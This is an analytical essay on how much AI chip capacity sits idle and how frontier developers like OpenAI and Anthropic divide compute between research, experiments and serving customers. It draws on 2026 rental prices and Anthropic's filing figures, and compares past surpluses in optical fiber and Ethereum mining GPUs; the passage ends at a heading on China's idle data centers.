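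Nvidia reported that idle jobs wasted about 5.5% of the GPU capacity in its research clusters, counting a job as idle once its GPUs had done nothing for a full hour. Some of these jobs had stalled, some needed only ordinary processors, and others were interactive sessions that people had left open. Nvidia cut the waste to about 1%. It built a program that ends idle jobs and frees their GPUs, with limits that users can adjust, and another that detects jobs reserving more GPUs than they use.

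Because of the one-hour rule, the 1% underestimates idleness. A job that calculates for one minute in every half hour would never count as idle, though its chips would do nothing 97% of the time. Nvidia reports that jobs using their chips inefficiently were its most common problem, idle jobs were moderately common, and healthy chips with no job were rare. If other developers' research clusters resemble Nvidia's, their largest source of unused compute is jobs that are already running.

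### Queues beside idle chips

The clearest examples of people waiting for underused chips come from universities. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* reports that 319 A100s at Princeton University had an average SM utilization of 29% over ten days in the fall of 2024. The median wait was almost two hours for jobs that asked for one GPU and two days for jobs that asked for several. This was partly because researchers had to guess how long their jobs would take. About 80% of the guesses were off by more than a factor of two, which makes it hard for the scheduler to fit jobs together.

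Much of the work at Princeton was probably not AI development. Chemistry, along with chemical and biological engineering, reserved 61% of the GPU time, while computer science reserved 5%. Filling the idle time would have sped up a good deal of science, but its effect on AI is uncertain.

Quotas cause a similar mismatch. *DeepShare* (2026) examined another university's cluster, with 219 GPUs split among 12 groups that each had a fixed monthly quota. Average utilization over a week was 19.8%. Groups submitted work in bursts during the day, used up their quotas and had to wait, even when other groups' chips were free.

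Utilization is even lower for interactive work. People who write code in a notebook (a document that runs pieces of a program on request) usually keep a GPU reserved while they read, think or take breaks. *NotebookOS* (2025) found that, over three months, these reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% did no work at all during the session they were reserved for.

These university and notebook figures fit with older ones. According to a 2025 review that Zhang and Liao cite, production clusters at companies such as Alibaba and Microsoft typically had utilizations of 25 to 50%. Low utilization was common before the AI boom and has persisted through shortages, so it is not a sign that the boom has produced too many chips.

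### How much slack a service needs

A company that serves customers cannot run its chips at 100% without making people wait. Dorsey and Kafonek (2026), in *Borrowing the Night*, explain how Runway, a developer of video-generation models, decides how much slack to keep. Let ρ be the share of capacity that requests use on average:

ρ = requests per second / (number of chips × requests each chip can serve per second)

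If a single chip serves requests that arrive at random, the average time from request to answer is the processing time divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the chip's utilization. A video that takes one minute to generate would take an average of ten minutes to arrive at 90% utilization, and 50 minutes at 98%. The delay grows steeply because a chip that is nearly always busy has almost no spare time to clear a backlog.

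Large fleets can run much fuller, because random bursts partly cancel out. A common rule is to have

number of chips = a + β√a

where *a* is the number of chips that would be busy on average and β is a safety factor. With β = 2, a service that keeps 25 chips busy needs 35, for a utilization of 71%. One that keeps 10,000 busy needs 10,200, for a utilization of 98%. This is one reason to expect frontier developers to waste less than the small clusters in Cast AI's survey.

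The rule covers random bursts but not the daily cycle, which affects fleets of every size. Runway's demand peaks around 9 a.m. US Eastern time and can fall to less than half that at its lowest. The company used to have to choose between idle chips at night and long waits in the morning. Now a program uses the past week's demand to plan how many machines each model needs, and moves the rest to research. A move takes 20 to 60 minutes because Runway keeps its research and customer systems separate for safety. Runway may interrupt research jobs on the borrowed machines.

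Runway's research teams also lend chips to each other. A shared queue uses whatever chips a team has reserved but doesn't need, and the team can always reclaim them, though this may take 20 to 30 minutes. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026), in *No Idle GPUs*, report that this sharing raised GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points. They don't give the starting level, but they say Runway's utilization is now about twice the industry norm.

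### Chips that are not running yet

All of these measurements leave out chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold, assuming a delay of three to six months between sale and use. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it had reduced this to weeks. But the full delay can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells them to a server manufacturer.

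A simple formula shows why so many chips can be waiting even when each one waits only briefly. If the total number of chips sold grows by a factor *g* each year, and installation takes *L* years, then

share not yet running = 1 − g^(−L)

The total roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a one-month delay leaves 9% of all chips ever sold waiting, a three-month delay leaves 24%, and a six-month delay leaves 42%. If the market were not growing, the share would be close to zero for any of these delays.

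In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the stock of AI chips to about triple again during the year, to around 60 million H100e by the end of 2026. If installation took one month, about 5 million H100e would be waiting to be installed, three times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If it took three months, about 14 million would be waiting. These are projections, and the true backlog could be larger if buildings and power have fallen behind.

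Nadella's remark in late 2025 about Microsoft's lack of powered buildings suggests that some companies had already fallen behind on installing chips, but it doesn't indicate how many chips were waiting. CoreWeave was speeding up its installations around the same time, so the problem evidently varied by company. High rents in late 2026 don't show whether it has eased, because if power is the bottleneck, the chips that have power become more valuable while others wait in storage.

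### What rental prices show

Rents are the best available evidence on installed chips that have no customer. H100s were scarce and expensive in 2023, when ChatGPT's success led to a rush for chips and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled. Rents then fell through 2024 and 2025 as supply caught up. But rents can fall even when all chips are busy, because each new generation does the same work more cheaply and owners of older chips have to lower their prices to compete.

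That makes the 2026 rise in H100 rents more telling, since it happened even though the chips were four years old and newer ones were arriving in record numbers.

| Date | Kind of price | Dollars per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.35 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals at newer cloud companies | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price without a contract | 3.53 |

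The first two prices come from SemiAnalysis and the last two from EconoTimes. The 38% rise from October to March is the most reliable comparison in the table because both prices are for the same kind of contract. The change from March to October mixes two measures.

The two October prices differ by 29% for much the same chip in nearly the same week. The higher one is the midpoint of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, so a small company with few customers counts about as much as a large one. The lower one comes from actual rentals and gives more weight to large deals. People who disagree about whether chips are scarce can each quote the price that supports their view, and a series that switches between the two measures can show a rise or fall even when the market hasn't changed.

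Large cloud companies raised prices too. In January 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, raised the price of H200 time reserved in advance in blocks by 15%, citing supply and demand. Cast AI says this broke a pattern of falling prices since 2006. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the tight market, since both were signing large contracts for more compute as their revenue grew.

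Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but chip rents held up. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 and H200 rents both rose in the week to November 28. Among newer Nvidia chips, the B200 rose to $9.52 an hour and the B300 fell to $10.85. These are implied prices, which may not be comparable with the October index, and one week is too short to show a trend. Still, if there had been a sudden surplus of chips, rents for the older H100 and H200 would probably have been among the first to fall.

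Share prices can also diverge from chip rental prices for quite a while, because share prices depend on profits expected over many years rather than on how many people need a chip this month. If investors become less willing to finance AI companies, those companies may not cut their compute spending until their existing contracts run out.

### Which idle chips a frontier developer could get

Chips can be scarce and underused at the same time because companies rent them for months or years but may need them for only minutes a day. If 100 companies each need 10 GPUs for 72 minutes a day and each rents its own, they take 1,000 GPUs off the market and use them 5% of the time. The next company to look for a GPU finds none and offers a higher price, so rents rise even though an average of 950 GPUs are idle.

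If the companies shared their chips and needed them at random times, an average of five companies would use them at once, and 100 GPUs would be enough about 99% of the time. Real companies would save less because many need chips during the same office hours. They would also have to trust each other's software and accept occasional waits, which few do so far.

A frontier developer cannot easily use these chips because the cloud company has already rented them out, and the customer would have to give them up or sublet them first. Each small cluster would also add little to the developer's compute. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Princeton's entire cluster of 319 older chips would have added less than 0.02%.

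Scattered chips could still generate training data or evaluate models, as the spare chips at Alibaba did, but each additional cloud company would add to the risk that someone steals the developer's model. That risk is easier to manage at a whole site with one owner, where fast links already connect the chips. So a competitor that cannot use its data center well is a much better source of compute than thousands of companies that each waste a few GPUs.

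Uninstalled chips are another large reserve. Frontier developers may already have a claim to many of them through contracts with cloud companies, and will be able to use them when the buildings are ready.

A developer can use its own idle chips sooner than anyone else's. Suppose it splits its compute evenly between customers and research, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and keeps enough chips to serve customers at the busiest hour. If demand swings smoothly between that peak and half of it, a quarter of the customer-serving chip time is free on average. Moving all of that time to research would raise research compute by 25%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some chips have to stay in reserve, each move takes time, and users in other time zones fill some of the quiet hours. Developers such as DeepSeek that already shift chips at night have part of this gain, so they have less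 left to gain.

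## Where AI companies' compute goes: training, experiments and serving users

Epoch AI estimated in a May 2026 publication that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. With the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. An idle chip is therefore more likely than not to be owned or rented by someone outside this group.

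Developers rarely publish how they split their compute between research and customers. Anthropic disclosed part of its split in October 2026, when it filed to go public.

### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed how its compute grew over time, and it gave the figures in electric power. The data centers it used had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn power into chips. In simplified form,

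H100e = power capacity / power per chip × speed relative to an H100

An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and other computing equipment. If OpenAI had used only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would have run 1.3 million of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a fleet of only GB200s would have equaled 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier, which gives 1.74 million H100e.

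OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a check on the estimate from power. Dividing it by plausible rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to that estimate. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because its main input, a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a competitor. OpenAI gave that figure in a memo to investors to advertise its lead in compute, as Tae Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so it had a motive to guess low. But Anthropic's cloud bill suggests the figure is too high, since the bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while 1.4 gigawatts is about 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google could explain part of the gap, as could growth concentrated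 late in the year.

For Google and Meta the difficulty is different. Epoch AI has good estimates of how many chips each company owns but has to guess how many its frontier researchers get. Its September 2026 update gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
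| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the chips running if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six. The 51% is probably too high, because a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer chips running. The share is still likely to be under half, but that depends on the installation delay, which nobody has measured across the industry.

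The figures also depend on whether a developer's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. It includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, because Anthropic pays for them. A developer may not be able to use such chips for research even when customers aren't using them.

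### Who uses the rest

About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. The other half goes to DeepMind and to uses such as recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and advertisements people see. Outside analysts thought recommender systems took about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025, before Meta shifted its priorities toward frontier AI. Beyond these two companies, likely uses include work by smaller developers and work on images, sound, biology and robotics, but Epoch AI does not estimate a share for each.

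Nearly all of this compute is used for AI, so the second link in the chain from spare chip to better system looks fairly safe for this hardware. The third link, that the user is a frontier developer, is less reliable on average but becoming more reliable. Epoch AI estimates that during 2025 OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic's from 209,000 to 1.19 million, a combined increase of 2.3 million. If the world's running stock tripled to 16 million, it grew by 10.7 million. The two companies would then have taken about 22% of the new compute, after starting the year with only 11% of the stock.

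The average share therefore understates how much of the compute from newly installed chips goes to frontier AI. But companies had planned most of these purchases, and a chip that becomes spare because its owner misjudged demand may be used differently.

OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of two developers that together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

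In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to that growth. The fall in AI companies' shares that autumn makes this conclusion less certain.

### Final training runs and the research around them

Final training runs use a small part of AI companies' research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, the latter two both Chinese developers. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, so the pattern holds across companies of very different sizes.

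MiniMax and Z.ai published their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. They did not publish the cost of each final run, so Denain and Wu calculated it from estimates of the FLOP that went into each released model:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP on H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed, takes 3.4 million chip-hours at an MFU of 25%, because each chip does about 8.9 × 10^17 useful FLOP an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $6.7 million. But Denain and Wu consider any MFU from 15 to 35% plausible for most training, and any price from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could have cost anywhere from $3.6 million to $17 million.

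They dealt with this by repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They also compared spending with the models released one quarter later, since a company pays for research months before customers see the result. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. That figure is too low because the total still includes the research spending on those models.

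These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy, so it usually has a higher MFU than experiments do. Suppose final runs take 10% of spending at an MFU of 30%, and everything else runs at 10%. If all chip-hours cost the same, final runs do

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 25%

of the arithmetic. The MFUs here are invented, but they show how a company could truthfully report that final runs took a tenth of its research budget and a quarter of its research FLOP.

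An extra chip may be even less likely to go to a final training run than these averages suggest, because many experiments, unlike a frontier training run, fit into a few spare hours on a small cluster. But if a developer expects a surplus to last, it could plan a larger final run around the extra chips.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final training runs, because they can copy ideas that the leaders have already tested. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. The data cover three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show whether spare compute would have a different effect at a company behind the frontier.

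The division between research and customers varies more. OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025, but research had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes research 60% of the total, though both figures rest on press reports of the company's accounts. Research's share was 79% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai in the first half. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in that half-year, so it had few paying customers. A developer's research share may reflect the size of its customer base more than its ambition.

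### Anthropic's 2026 accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, became public on October 26. An amendment a week later added third-quarter data. The figures below show spending on compute and infrastructure, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue |
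|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.4 | 4.7 | 72% |
| Second | 5.6 | 11.6 | 48% |
| Third | 9.9 | 17.0 | 58% |

The third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), and the second-quarter figures come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. The half-year total for compute, $8.945 billion, comes from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Over the nine months, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion, more than four times the $4.4 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra.

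Press accounts conflict on how Anthropic used this compute. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year and the cost of research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion. The two add up to $12.1 billion, well above the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including researchers' pay.

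The $2.4 billion figure fits better with other reporting. It is 27% of the total, and Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third went to customers. The remaining 73% may have gone to research. Research's share could be lower if some of that money paid for free users or employees' everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's model, or higher if the $2.4 billion includes costs other than compute. These accounts show that research took most of the compute, but not whether it took 60% or 75%.

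Some AI research compute goes to safety work rather than to making systems more capable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20. Research driven by AI used about 12%. A shortage of researchers might leave spare chips without experiments to run, but the 12% share suggests that AI agents can supply some of the missing labor. One week is a small sample, however, and an unusual training run could have shifted both shares.

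### Fixed commitments and customers who can leave

Anthropic has promised to spend far more on compute than its customers have promised to spend on Claude. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895 billion by the time of the amended filing, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Reports from a week earlier gave lower totals, partly because they left out leases or newer deals.

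The contracts run for up to 20 years, but the payments will not be spread evenly. If they were, $895 billion would come to $45 billion a year, not far above Anthropic's annual spending rate of $39 billion in the third quarter. Deals with SpaceX alone give Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, or roughly $35 billion a year.

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the second quarter alone.

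If customers left, Anthropic would still owe much of the money for its chips, as under any take-or-pay contract, so using them for research would add little cost. At first, though, Anthropic could cut the amount of compute it buys. It bought about half of its third-quarter compute, $5.0 billion worth, under short-term commitments. These cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, so it would probably give up those chips first. A fall in demand in late 2026 would therefore leave some of the surplus with cloud companies, which would have to find other users for it.

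That is likely to change. Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term chips with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. The more it does so, the larger the share of any later surplus it will keep. A severe enough fall in revenue would break the pattern again, because a company that cannot pay its bills loses its chips. Lenders have already considered this possibility, and Broadcom, which will supply chips for a $63 billion lease, has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. The lessor would then presumably look for another tenant.

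### What developers did when compute ran short

When compute ran short in 2026, AI developers limited how much their customers could use. In April, cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending that year, but Axios judged that this still would not buy enough compute to meet demand. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) describes heavy AI users who ran into limits after only a few prompts and planned their working days around the hours when the limits were looser.

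Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy hours. It could have avoided some of this by moving chips from research to serving users, and the fact that it didn't suggests that research had a protected share. Other explanations are that moving chips takes time, that some chips suit one kind of work better than another, and that a limit lasting a few hours may disrupt less work than interrupting a training run.

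OpenAI went further and closed Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute. Video takes a lot of computation per customer, so closing one product could make room for a great many text requests or a good deal of research. The closure is clear evidence that a frontier developer moves chips between uses, but weaker evidence about the fourth link, because the freed chips could have gone to OpenAI's other products.

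Anthropic gave customers some of its new capacity at once. When it leased Colossus 1 in May, it doubled the five-hour limits for paying users of its programming tool, Claude Code, and stopped lowering them at peak hours for individual subscribers, according to *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute*. This is the most direct public case of a frontier developer deciding how to use a large block of extra chips. The announcement linked the chips to customers, but companies have much more reason to advertise higher limits than larger experiments. Some of the site, or of the better chips it freed elsewhere, may have gone to research.

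### What developers say they would do with more

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in a 2026 interview that the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when that makes customers harder to serve (Podcast Digest, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Above that minimum, he said, it can move chips among model development, internal use and customers (Sozai's transcript of the same interview). Rao was stating the company's intentions when it was about to seek investors. His account fits what Anthropic did in the shortage, but nobody outside the company has checked it against records of how it used its compute.

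If a developer reserves a minimum amount of compute for research, additional compute can go entirely to customers until their demand is met. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, reserves 60 for research and has customers who want 55. The customers get only 40. If 15 more units arrive, customers get all of them, and any units after that go to research.

Under this rule, a developer with more demand than it can serve can also lose some of that demand without freeing any compute. If customers want 45 units instead of 55, the developer still can't satisfy them, so no chips move to research. Research gains chips only when demand drops below 40.

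No company would follow such a rule exactly. A manager would compare the least valuable customer request with the next experiment, and would sometimes choose the experiment. The developer could also lower its prices to attract more customers. According to Podcast Digest, Anthropic did this when it released Opus 4.5, because customers had been using its smaller Sonnet model for problems that suited Opus. If surplus compute leads to lower prices, it may be used for more inference.

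OpenAI has said more publicly about how much compute it wants than about how it would divide a surplus. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that its capacity gave it a competitive advantage over Anthropic. That advantage could come from better models, looser usage limits for customers or both.

### The next chip compared with the average chip

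Anthropic's accounts show roughly where its additional compute spending went between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The cost of serving customers rose by 135%, or $1.4 billion, from about $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion. Total compute spending rose by at least $4.6 billion. This is a minimum because the 2025 figure it uses, $4.4 billion, covers the first nine months of the year rather than the first six. Serving customers therefore accounted for at most about 30% of the increase, and the rest went to research and whatever else the total includes.

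The third quarter looks similar, though the evidence is weaker. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion over the second quarter, and compute spending grew by $4.3 billion. In the first half, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80. At that rate, earning the new revenue would have taken $0.8 billion of the added compute spending. Even if the expensive short-term chips doubled the cost of serving, it would have taken $1.6 billion, still well under half of the increase. This calculation leaves out customers who used more without paying more, and there were probably many of them after Anthropic doubled its limits.

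Newly leased chips visibly went to customers in May, while most of the added spending over the year went elsewhere. Both can be true because allocation probably differs between the short and long term. In the weeks after a shortage eases, new chips probably go to customers who were waiting to use the product. Over a year, the company plans its research around the compute it expects to have, and the amount it reserves for research grows with the total. If customers are still waiting, an unexpected surplus lasting a few weeks would therefore add less to research than Anthropic's average research share suggests, and if they are not, it would add more.

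Better AI may also raise the value of chips in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

with labor including work done by AI. If AI triples the effective amount of labor, an extra chip adds 3^0.55, or about 1.8 times, as much progress as before. Research compute has to triple too before the value of an extra chip falls back to its old level. Tadepalli infers that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute as its models made its researchers more productive. The exponents are assumptions, and the same improvement in the models makes customers willing to pay more for chips. It is still a reason to expect research to compete strongly for spare compute at a company whose AI does much of the research work.

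Spending data can't separate these forces, because a dollar buys fewer chip-hours when rents rise and Anthropic chose its purchases for particular uses. The clearest evidence would be a record of what every chip did in the weeks before and after a block of capacity arrived unexpectedly. Anthropic has begun to publish parts of such a record. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and it expects its own numbers to shift if companies agreed to slow down together. Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposing that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of every job. With such logs from several developers, an outsider could measure how much of an unexpected surplus went to research within a week, a month or a year.

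## Four cases of surplus capacity and what became of it

No AI company has published such logs from a time when it suddenly had spare chips, but past surpluses can serve as a rougher test. After 2000, telecom companies had far more optical fiber than they could use. In 2022, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were left with millions of idle graphics chips. Since 2022, China has built many AI data centers that lack customers. The fourth surplus, xAI's Colossus 1, is the only one that a frontier developer took over quickly and almost whole.

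### Optical fiber after 2000

An optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. Before it can be used, a company has to install lasers and receivers at its ends, which engineers call lighting the fiber. According to industry estimates from 2001 and 2002, just under 3% of US long-distance fiber was in use.

That figure makes the surplus look worse than it was. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber laid in it, so companies laid many more strands than they needed and planned to light most of them later. In an AI data center the chips are the largest expense, so leaving 97% of them idle would waste a much larger share of the money spent.

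Still, companies built too much because they expected traffic to grow far faster than it did. WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet's main network, said traffic was doubling every 100 days. Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T showed in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 25,000 and the second by 16.

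In the late 1990s, engineers also began sending 80 or more colors of light through each strand instead of one, each color carrying its own data. This multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground, and demand did not keep up in the short run. More efficient software could likewise raise the capacity of existing AI chips faster than demand grows.

Wholesale prices on major routes, such as New York to London, fell by roughly 90% within a few years. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide cable network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with more than $20 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom followed in July 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history, though accounting fraud contributed to its collapse.

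A simple calculation shows why the surplus lasted so long. Suppose traffic grows by 60% a year, very roughly its pace in the mid-2000s, and each strand's capacity stays the same. Use then takes almost eight years to grow from 2.7% to 100%:

0.027 × 1.6^7.7 ≈ 1

The history fits this fairly well. According to an often-quoted estimate, about 85% of US fiber capacity was still unused in 2005. The busiest routes seem to have filled up only toward the end of the decade. Nobody has a good count of the strands that never carried any data.

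Many of the services that eventually used the cables did not exist when companies laid them. YouTube opened in 2005, Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and video came to dominate internet traffic. Google started buying dark fiber around 2005. Cheap capacity helped these businesses grow, but that took years, and most of the investors who had paid for the cables lost their money before then.

Fiber could sit unused for eight years because a cable lasts 25 years or more, so the wait used up about a third of its life. An AI chip left idle that long would lose most or all of its useful life. Sources disagree about how fast AI chips lose value. *警惕算力泡沫* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, warns that AI hardware may soon depreciate in under two years. But according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a column by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, some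 high-end chips in China still sell for 70% of their original price after five years. Those resale prices are high because of a shortage, so they would probably fall in a glut large enough to leave chips idle for years.

### Graphics chips after Ethereum mining ended

Before September 15, 2022, people could earn Ethereum's coins by having a computer make guesses until one passed a mathematical test. Graphics cards were good at this work, known as mining. That day, in an event called the Merge, Ethereum switched to a system in which people put up coins as a deposit instead, and none of the network's mining hardware could mine Ethereum any longer.

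Miners had been making about 900 trillion guesses per second. A fairly new Nvidia card, the RTX 3080, made about 100 million per second, and an older AMD card, the RX 580, about 30 million. The network therefore needed the equivalent of 9 to 30 million cards, or 18 million if the average card made 50 million guesses per second. The true number of cards was somewhat lower because some miners used machines that could only mine.

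On paper, the 18 million cards had the peak speed of about 550,000 H100s, if the average card could do 30 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. That average is an assumption, since new Nvidia cards were faster and old AMD cards much slower. More than two years later, OpenAI had the equivalent of only about 386,000 H100s.

The mining cards were nearly useless for training large models, partly because they had too little memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training it takes several times more. Most of the cards had between 6 and 12 gigabytes, so a developer would have needed about 14 ten-gigabyte cards just to hold the model, compared with two 80-gigabyte H100s.

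The connections between cards were a greater obstacle. Mining requires little communication between cards, so miners usually attached each one by the cheapest link, which carried at most about 1 gigabyte per second. The chips in an H100 server can send each other about 450 gigabytes per second. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange their results. Sending 140 gigabytes once takes about 140 seconds over the miner's link and about 0.3 seconds inside the H100 server. Miners could have bought better machines to hold the cards, but the cost would have cancelled much of the saving.

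Software and licensing also limited reuse. Most AI programs ran best on Nvidia chips, which ruled out many of the AMD cards. Nvidia's license for its consumer graphics software also prohibited use in data centers, except for cryptocurrency. A miner could therefore run a warehouse of consumer cards under the license, but not rent them out to an AI company.

Some miners moved to smaller cryptocurrencies. Mining capacity on Ethereum Classic, which worked much like the old Ethereum, grew several times over within about a day. The total payout did not grow, so each card earned much less. An RTX 3080 drawing 230 watts uses 5.5 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 55 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many miners soon earned less than that per card and were better off switching their cards off. AI chips in 2026, by contrast, still earn many times the cost of their electricity.

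Gamers bought many of the remaining cards. Used RTX 3080s cost about half as much in the fall of 2022 as at the start of the year, and Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to October was down 51% from a year earlier. Both declines began before the Merge, as cryptocurrency prices dropped and shops had too much stock, so the freed cards explain only part of them. There is no reliable count of how many cards went to gamers, stayed in storage or became scrap.

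AI did use a small part of the surplus. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, came out a few weeks before the Merge and ran on a single gaming card. Some owners rented out their cards through online marketplaces for this kind of work. HIVE, a Canadian mining company, said in 2023 that it had about 38,000 professional-grade Nvidia GPUs and was moving some of them to AI. All 38,000 would have been only 0.2% of 18 million cards.

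The best-known conversion from mining to AI is CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner in 2017 and later became one of the largest AI cloud companies. It was renting out GPUs for other work by 2019, well before the Merge, and it built its AI business mostly on chips it bought for that purpose. In August 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips to buy more. Its experience running large numbers of GPUs was more useful to the AI business than its mining cards were.

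AI companies also reused miners' buildings and power. Core Scientific, which mined mainly Bitcoin, agreed in 2024 to supply CoreWeave with about 200 megawatts for AI chips. Bitcoin machines can't run AI models, so Core Scientific had to remove them before the site could be used for AI.

Timing may also have mattered. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, eleven weeks after the Merge, and the rush for AI chips began in 2023. If demand had been higher in September, AI companies might have found uses for the better cards, but slow links would still have kept most of those cards out of frontier training.

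### China's idle AI data centers

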